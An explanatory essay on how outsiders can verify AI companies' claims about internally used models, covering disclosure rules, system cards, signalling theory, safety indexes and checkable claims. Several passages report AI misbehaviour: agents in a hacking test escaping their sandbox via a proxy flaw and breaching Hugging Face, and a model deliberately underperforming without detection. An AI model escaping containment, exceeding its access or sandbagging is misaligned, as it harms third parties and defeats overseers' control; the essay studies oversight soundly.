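# Verifiable evidence about internal AI development as a basis for public trust in AI companies

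## What outsiders can and cannot see inside an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train these models, test them with their own staff and use many of them internally before anyone else can. They never release some of them. An internal model is any model that its developer uses inside the company, whether or not it goes on sale. The companies say they handle internal models safely, but regulators, customers and the public mostly cannot check this claim because the companies hold the records that would confirm or refute it: training logs, test results, incident tickets and the models themselves. Verifiable evidence is evidence that others can check, and how much of it outsiders need depends on how much they can already see.

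### One model from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published a fair amount about its development before release. A model in training exists as a series of checkpoints, saved copies of its numerical weights that staff can run and test. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the training run was OpenAI's largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic). It was also the company's first run in which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. An outsider worried about safety would want details of this arrangement, since a faulty supervising model could pass on its faults. Axios reported it on release day, after the training had ended.

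While Astra was still in development, other OpenAI models did harm from inside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It had switched off the usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. The test machines had no direct internet access, only a proxy for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and took test solutions from its production database. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so testing public products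 would not have covered it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, and OpenAI named its own models as the cause the following week. OpenAI did not disclose an earlier warning until its technical report of 26 August. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff had let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June alert. The public heard of the breach promptly because the victim had its own security team. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have depended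 on OpenAI to disclose what happened.

The breach delayed Astra's release, although OpenAI says the model was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in the unreleased model. Critical is a grade in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. By that account, the government's knowledge of the decision depended on OpenAI choosing to share it.

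OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward on practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had not previously covered every training and inference run that used tools. That is a large gap for a company to admit, and nobody could have found it by using an OpenAI product.

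OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's staff used Astra. The model first had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, and a failure could block internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before giving staff wider access to it as a coding agent. A monitoring system could page people with the power to stop a job. The account is three paragraphs long and doesn't include when staff began using Astra, how many used it, or how many workloads OpenAI paused.

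Once Astra is released, customers can give it tasks and measure the results, which outsiders could not do before. But they can test only the version they have access to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the company's published results on writing exploits came from Astra with "Daybreak Blue" access, a special tier for cyber defenders, rather than the default configuration, so someone with an ordinary account is testing a different setup.

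Astra's history fits a general pattern. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that current rules require little disclosure while a company develops and uses a model internally, and tie most duties to external release. Release also brings public scrutiny that internal use doesn't, and companies often fix the problems that become visible. One exception to the lack of disclosure is California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*), though these too are the developer's own assessments.

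| Stage | The public sees | A regulator sees | A customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | What the company announces | The same, plus what the company volunteers or must file | What the public sees |
| Testing and internal use | Announcements, and incidents that reach an outside victim | The same, plus periodic risk summaries where the law requires them | What the public sees |
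| Release | The system card, press briefings and outside tests of the product | The same, plus any report the law requires | The behaviour of the version on sale |

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition fits their main worry, which is that outsiders cannot use public evidence to judge the risks of systems kept inside companies. They expect the most advanced systems to exist there first, and think some may never be released.

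Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that performs privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. The definition does not require exclusively internal use, so it also covers models the company sells. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only the developer can use, and acknowledge that outsiders find it especially hard to estimate what such a model can do, and so what a thief could do with it.

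Under the exclusive definition, Astra stopped being an internal deployment on 3 September, when customers could buy access, though OpenAI's engineers presumably kept using it. Its permissions inside the company and its chances of damaging the next model's training did not change with the release. The task-based definition therefore looks better suited to questions of safety. The two definitions are also closer than their wording suggests, since Stix and colleagues themselves emphasise the safeguards and permissions an internal system may have, who gets privileged access to it, and its use for high-value work such as automating AI research. Internal deployment here means the use of a model for the developer's own work, such as coding, research or producing training data.

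The Hugging Face agents are an awkward case because OpenAI was testing them rather than using them for its own work, and taking an evaluation is not a privileged task the way running one is. But they were still internal models, and an account of internal safety that excluded models under test would have omitted the July breach.

### System cards and risk reports

Much of what the public knows about internal models comes from two kinds of document, both normally written by the developer. The first, the system card, accompanies a model at release and lists the tests the developer ran, the scores, the safeguards and the known weaknesses. In Astra's card, OpenAI reports some unflattering findings, including that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was, and that in adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without detection.

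This candour is welcome, but it does not let outsiders check what the card reports. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Readers cannot recount the flags because both the tasks and the flags are OpenAI's. Cards also change after publication. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Companies should make such corrections, but anyone who relied on the release-day card still relied on some wrong numbers.

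A risk report describes how dangerous a company's models are and what limits that danger, and it can cover unreleased models. Anthropic publishes such reports. Charnock and colleagues cite its April 2026 report on a model named Claude Mythos Preview for the facts that Anthropic's staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before wide internal deployment. Outsiders occasionally write risk reports too. METR published one in May 2026 after four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models.

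System cards are published when models are released, so they can miss internal work that isn't tied to a particular product. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a standalone report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a summary for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. One of the disclosures they most want is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. OpenAI's three paragraphs on Astra's internal deployment don't include this figure. Charnock and colleagues concede that better reports would not be enough, because readers without access to the models and the systems around them cannot confirm what a report contains, and a developer could understate its risks.

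### Verifiable claims, verification and audit

The proposal that AI companies should make claims others can check is older than the present generation of models. It took shape at a workshop in April 2019 and in the report that followed, Brundage, Avin and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). More than 80 AI organisations had by then published statements of ethical principle, and people outside them were poorly placed to tell whether conduct matched the principles. The authors wanted developers to move on to verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true evidence and arguments can bear on. They recommended ten mechanisms for supporting such claims:

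- **Institutions:** third-party auditing, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails, interpretability research (the study of how a model produces its outputs) and privacy-preserving machine learning.
- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics who want to test industry's claims.

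*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified and that a developer that makes verifiable claims may still be untrustworthy in other ways. Its opening examples reflect the concerns of that time: a user asks whether a translation service protects private documents, and a regulator tries to trace the cause of a driverless car accident.

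*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm can arise even from a model that a company never deploys externally. It also gives several reasons to expect tests of public products to reveal less over time. Developers may keep dangerous systems in-house or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. They may also publish less about risks for fear of helping criminals. As systems grow more complex, the final output reveals less about how the system produced it, and more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's findings on Astra give some support to that last point, though they come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

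Brundage and colleagues also define four terms. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, someone with the right logs could verify OpenAI's statement that it restarted its large training run on 28 August. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. OpenAI carried out an evaluation when it planted decoy targets in a simulated hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors from outside the company, with deep access to non-public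 information.

People easily confuse verification with evaluation. An outsider who verified the decoy result would have confirmed that OpenAI ran the test and got those numbers. It would take further evaluation to tell whether the decoys resemble the openings an agent would find in a real network, and they might not, even if every number is right.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) objects to the way companies often talk about earning trust, as though more of it were always better. Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is the other party's honesty, competence and reliability. Polls measure trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures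 don't show whether a particular doctor or journalist deserves to be trusted.

People can misplace both trust and distrust, and both errors cause harm. O'Neill cites the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who distrusted the measles vaccine and so left their children at risk of the disease. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the proper aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". For AI companies, the aim is public trust that matches their trustworthiness. Evidence would serve that aim equally well whether it led people to stop trusting a careless developer or to rely on a careful one.

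The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust raises the possibility that people cannot will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness. O'Neill argues that such evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. In everyday life we rely on repeated dealings with people we know, but with remote institutions and arcane expertise we need indirect evidence. She treats audit as one source of it, provided that non-experts can understand the results.

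She also narrows the task, since people usually need to know whether a particular claim or commitment is reliable and seldom need to judge an institution's overall character. A reader might reasonably believe OpenAI about the dates of its training pause, which could be checked against logs, without believing its statement that Astra is its most aligned model to date.

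## Why a company's own safety assurances carry little weight

Suppose a company announces that the controls on its internal models are adequate, meaning that its staff would notice a misbehaving model and could stop it in time. Nobody outside has checked this, so it is a self-report: a company's statement about its own safety with no outside check. There is a short argument that listeners should hardly change their minds on hearing it:

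1. The company knows much more about its controls than its listeners do.
2. It gains if they believe that the controls are adequate.
3. A company with inadequate controls can make the same announcement just as easily.
4. So both kinds of company will usually make it, and hearing it does little to tell listeners which kind they are dealing with.

A company can know about safety problems before the public does. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning two months before the public learned of it. A company also benefits when customers, regulators and investors believe it is safe. Investors have mattered more to Anthropic since its stock-market debut in November 2026, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

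The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can hold even if nobody lies. Careless companies often haven't looked for problems. If staff have never tested whether their monitoring covers every training run, they can sincerely say that they know of no gaps. The argument doesn't imply that any particular assurance is false. A careful company's assurance is true, but listeners can't distinguish it from a careless company's.

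### How far an assurance should move a listener

A company's assurance that its controls are adequate can be weak evidence that they are. Suppose that 100 of 200 companies have adequate controls, and that 99% of the adequate companies and 90% of the inadequate ones say their controls are adequate. Then 99 adequate and 90 inadequate companies give the assurance. For a listener who knows nothing else about a company, hearing the assurance raises the chance that its controls are adequate from 50% to 99/189, or about 52%.

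If an outsider runs a check that 95 of 100 adequate companies pass, but only 20 of 100 inadequate ones do, then 95 of the 115 companies that pass are adequate. A pass therefore raises the listener's belief that a company is adequate from 50% to about 83%.

| What the listener learns | Adequate companies | Inadequate companies | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives the assurance | 99% | 90% | 52% |
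| The company declines to give it | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| The company passes the check | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| The company fails the check | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| The company passes a lax check | 95% | 80% | 54% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio between the two percentages in a row. That ratio is 1.1 for the assurance and 4.75 for the check. A sceptic who starts at 20% would move to about 22% on hearing the assurance and to about 54% on seeing the company pass the check. Repeating the assurance doesn't help much either. Ten assurances would add up if they were independent, but the same company issues all ten for the same reasons.

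These percentages are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The conclusion depends on the assumption that inadequate companies almost always give the assurance. The bottom row shows that an outside check is barely better evidence than the company's word if 80% of inadequate companies can pass it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked by listeners. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker sees it. The listener hears the message and chooses an action, which the listener wants to match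 the number. The speaker wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount, *b*. If the speaker is a company and the listener is a regulator, the number could represent how well the company's controls work, the action how much the regulator relies on them, and *b* the extra reliance the company wants.

A company can't credibly report its exact number in this setting. If the regulator took every number at face value, a company at 0.5 would report 0.5 + *b*, and the regulator would learn to discount it. The company can still credibly report a coarse category. When *b* is 0.1, the most it can convey is whether its number is above or below 0.3, and the regulator responds with reliance of 0.65 or 0.15, respectively. A company at exactly 0.3 would like reliance of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the two messages. Companies above 0.3 prefer the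 higher response and those below it prefer the lower, so each reports its category truthfully. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information, and the regulator should ignore them all.

Cheap talk can be informative, but its value depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. An AI company that calls a government security agency because its model has escaped onto the internet wants roughly what the agency wants, so the agency should probably believe it. Public safety assurances are less credible. If companies want the public to rely on them as much as possible regardless of the truth, and one wording earns more reliance than the others, they will all use that wording.

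Michael Spence had already described one solution in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see how long applicants spent in education. Less productive workers are worth a wage of 1 and more productive workers a wage of 2. In the same units, a year of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The raise of 1 is worth the 0.75 that this education costs a more productive worker, but not the 1.5 it costs a less productive one. Employers can then use education to tell the two apart, even if it teaches them nothing.

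A signal of safety separates careful companies from careless ones only if it is harder for careless ones to send, so expense alone isn't enough. A careless company can produce a long safety report for about as much money as a careful one. Letting an outsider inspect the logs and publish what they show takes a careful company some staff time, while a careless one may end up with a damaging report. Outsiders also have to be able to see the signal. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was presumably expensive, but outsiders know about it from OpenAI, so its value as a signal rests partly on a self-report.

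### When silence is bad news

Now suppose the company can offer more than words. It has evidence it can show or withhold but can't fake, such as its score out of 100 on a test that everyone accepts. Under fairly simple conditions, companies will reveal all such evidence without being forced to, as Sanford Grossman found in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom found in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

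Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every company kept quiet, the audience would assume each scored 50, so any company above 50 would do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, the audience knows that the silent ones score between 0 and 50, and assumes 25. Companies above 25 then publish, the audience assumes 12.5, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the audience correctly assumes that any company still silent has the lowest score.

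This argument assumes that the audience knows the company has the evidence. If it held for AI companies, outsiders wouldn't need much else, because they could ask for the evidence and assume the worst of any company that refused. Without that assumption, the unravelling stops partway, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

Suppose 300 of 400 companies have run the test, and the audience knows this but can't tell which ones. A company that hasn't run the test would score 50 on average if it did. Companies with scores below about 33 can now hide by staying silent. There are 100 of them, averaging about 17, and the audience can't distinguish them from the 100 that haven't run the test. The audience's best guess about a silent company is the average of 17 and 50, which is about 33, so a company with a score of 20 gains by staying silent. The range of scores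 worth hiding shrinks as testing becomes more common. If the audience were 99% sure that any given company had run the test, only those with scores below about 9 would hide.

AI companies are mostly in Dye's situation. OpenAI's system card for Astra omits how many internal workloads its monitoring system paused. The number may be embarrassing, or nobody may have counted, and a reader can't tell which. A company may also withhold details of its security system because publishing them can help attackers, but a company with poor security can give the same reason. This suggests that outsiders could learn a good deal just by establishing which tests a company has run, because a company known to have the results can't pass for one that doesn't.

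### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers' attempts to grade AI companies from the outside give some idea of how self-reporting works in practice. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering areas such as outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting, but it created no mechanism for monitoring compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

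The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats.

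These scores reflect the public evidence the researchers found, not the share of promises kept. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, the same as one that doesn't protect them, which is Dye's problem again. A company can also earn a point by publishing a document, and nobody checked that these documents were accurate. Some points were very easy to get. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

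The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to testing the theory of unravelling because it measures disclosure directly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Seven companies supplied their own transparency reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

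Part of that fall comes from changes in the measurement. The set of companies changed, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but no longer did so in 2025.

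Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the index's ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If audiences treated silence as the worst possible news, companies would be competing to publish and scores would be rising towards the top. Dye's result may explain why audiences don't, since a silent company may have nothing to disclose. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, and outsiders can't tell how many had measured the overlap. It's also possible that customers don't care, or that disclosure helps competitors. The index can't separate these explanations.

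Both of these studies are largely about documents, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators. The evidence came mostly from public material, along with a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, each grading the areas they knew best and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

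| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades involve a lot of judgement, and some of the indicators are contestable. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could have excellent internal controls and still decline to sign. The more serious limitation, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, is that it can't independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose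 this.

The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its evaluations and into Hugging Face. The panel may well have been right about the breadth of the testing, but it had no way to examine OpenAI's internal network and check whether the test machines could contain the models. Expert graders can weigh public evidence more carefully than ordinary readers, but most of that evidence is still self-reported.

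### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company's promise about its future conduct should carry more weight than a description of its present conduct, because the company loses something if it breaks the promise, though how much it loses varies. The best-known promise of this kind is Anthropic's promise to pause.

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily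 pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) explained the new version in a blog post that gives three reasons for restructuring the policy but doesn't mention the pause. One reason is that the capability levels were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

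Anthropic's other two reasons were external. It had hoped that governments would act as capabilities grew, but the political climate had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. It also judged that one company might not be able to meet the stricter requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND. The report says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. Mentat's critical article *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes a further argument from the new policy, that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

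In place of the old structure, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It describes these goals as public targets "rather than being hard commitments". It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and requires outside review of the report in some circumstances, though its models at the time didn't yet trigger that requirement.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. On LessWrong, where the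 post also appears, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it fits with the employee's concession. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

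The pledge carried little weight as evidence, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for dropping it and a lone pause might have achieved little. Anthropic wrote the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and could change the terms, so the main consequence of dropping the pledge was criticism, which it accepted. Outsiders had valued the pledge because it was supposed to hold when competitors were pressing ahead and safeguards were lagging, which are roughly the conditions Anthropic gave as reasons for changing it.

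The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

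### When a self-report deserves more weight

The 52% calculation assumes a statement that nearly every company would like to make. Statements that a company would presumably rather not make deserve more belief. For example, Anthropic has admitted that it can no longer argue strongly for low biological risk. If it had a strong argument, it would have good reason to present it. OpenAI also acknowledged in August that its monitoring had missed some training and inference runs, and it's hard to see why a company with complete monitoring would say that.

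Even these admissions call for caution. Saying that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, so the admission about biology is more flattering than the one about monitoring. Companies also choose when to disclose problems, and OpenAI disclosed the June warning only after the victim had made the breach public. Admitting one weakness doesn't show that there are no others. Anthropic's public risk reports contain redactions, so readers can't be sure what they would think of the full versions.

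Repeated dealings can also keep a supplier honest, because a regular business customer can ask questions and leave if the answers turn out to be false. In the transparency index, the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, and such companies were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers or to both. Demand for information from regular customers could explain this, but these three may instead have fewer secrets worth keeping, since they aren't competing to build the most capable models.

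Concern for its reputation may not keep a company honest about its internal models, because false claims about them can be hard to expose. Suppose the company gains 10 from a false assurance and loses 100 if outsiders find out. On average, it benefits from lying if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Customers soon test claims about products, so false ones are likely to be exposed. For claims about internal models, the chance may be very low, so a company that is reliable about its products can still be unreliable about its internal models. Legal penalties for false statements would raise the loss, but they also depend on someone finding out.

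Outside checks can add weight even to statements that nobody has checked, because a company that doesn't know which of its claims an outsider will examine has to be careful with all of them. Suppose the risk of exposure cut the share of inadequate companies giving a safety assurance from 90% to 50%, while 99% of adequate companies still gave it. The assurance would then raise a listener's belief that the company is adequate from 50% to about 66%.

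## What makes a claim about internal models checkable

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, so an outside assessor can do little with a vague claim. A company might say, for example, "We use our internal models safely." If an outsider then finds that a model rewrote part of the training code and nobody looked at the result, the company can reply that the code was fine, or that the model was only an experiment. The claim is too vague for any finding to oblige the company to withdraw it.

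A checkable claim is precise enough that someone other than its author could use stated evidence to show that it is false. It needs seven parts: a subject, a period, a property, a threshold, the evidence, a checker, and the assumptions that the checker leaves untested.

### From a reassurance to a checkable claim

The training pipeline is a good place to start. It consists of the code, data and settings a company uses to produce its next model. Charnock and colleagues single it out because a model working on the pipeline could introduce errors or sabotage that pass unnoticed into later models.

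To be checkable, a claim about "our internal models" has to define them so that an outsider could list them. Defining them by product name would leave out unreleased models, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach. It is better to define them by a permission, so that the claim covers every model, released or not, that can change the training pipeline. The claim also has to state the period it covers, because otherwise it could be true only of the past week. A period of July to September would match the quarterly summaries that California already requires.

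"Safely" is hard to check, so the company has to replace it with something that leaves a record, for example that its systems logged each change and that a person reviewed it before it took effect. "Reviewed" also needs a definition, since it could otherwise include an engineer approving a thousand lines in ten seconds. Charnock and colleagues want developers to state the method of review, including whether the reviewer had help from AI. Here "reviewed" can mean that a named engineer opened the whole change and recorded a decision. A change reviewed this way can still be harmful, so the company is claiming much less than safety, but evidence could now show its claim to be false.

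The obvious threshold for logging is every change. For review, the company might claim 60%. A reader may think this is too low, but can now object to a specific number. How changes are counted also matters. If models made 900 trivial changes and 100 changes to the code that decides which behaviour earns a reward, staff could review only the trivial ones and report 90%. A second threshold, requiring review of all changes to reward code and monitoring code, would close that loophole.

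Thresholds can also be relative. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming "than the tested baselines", which were recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. (Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.) A reader who misses the comparison will take this for a much stronger finding, but it would still hold if Sol and the baselines were equally dangerous.

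| Part | The claim about the training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Subject | Every model, released or not, with permission to change the pipeline |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September |
| Property | The company logged each change, and an engineer reviewed it before it took effect |
| Threshold | 100% logged; at least 60% reviewed, and 100% for reward and monitoring code |
| Evidence | The code's version history, the change log and the review records |
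| Checker | A named outside assessor, who chooses which records to inspect |
| Assumptions | The company listed every code repository that feeds the pipeline, and its account labels correctly separate models from people |

Suppose the version history contains 10,000 changes by models, and 6,200 of them (62%) have a review record. The assessor picks 300 of those records at random and looks for signs that the engineer opened the change. If 1% of all the review records were empty approvals, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample with no empty approvals is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the records are empty, which would put the true share of reviewed changes above 61%. But if 20 of the 300 are empty, the best estimate of the true share falls to about 58%. Twenty is too many to attribute to chance, so the assessor should report that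 the claim is false.

### Completeness, identity and currency

An assessor who samples records can't find a change that was never recorded. Completeness, meaning that the evidence covers every relevant model, run and log, is hard to establish because an assessor who sees only what the company hands over can't see what is missing. Financial auditors deal with this by comparing records that different people keep for different purposes, and the same approach should work here. The software that allocates chips to jobs has to track every training run, whether or not the safety team does. If it lists 1,000 runs in the quarter and the safety team's log lists 940, the assessor can ask about the other 60. A comparison like this could have exposed the gap in monitoring that OpenAI admitted in August.

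The comparison requires a full list of internal models, and companies may not have one. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a developer has to build and reconcile that list.

An assessor with complete records may still examine the wrong model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all deployments.

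Two copies of a model with the same weights can present different risks if one has more tools, wider permissions or weaker filters. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, warn that results at one level of scope may not carry over to another, and that it is hard to tell which component of an agent caused a change in its performance. A claim that the company tested "the same agent" that its staff use should cover the weights, instructions, tools and monitors. Technical methods can prove that two sets of weights match, but matching weights don't show that the other components are the same.

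Findings also go out of date. Even if the claim about July to September was true, it becomes a worse guide over time to what the company is doing now. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the pipeline claim, one condition might be that no additional model gains permission to change the pipeline.

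The frequency of checks should depend on how quickly the thing being checked changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly enough for periodic deep assessments, while a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software configurations can drift from day to day, so they need continuous automated monitoring.

### Which facts are worth claiming

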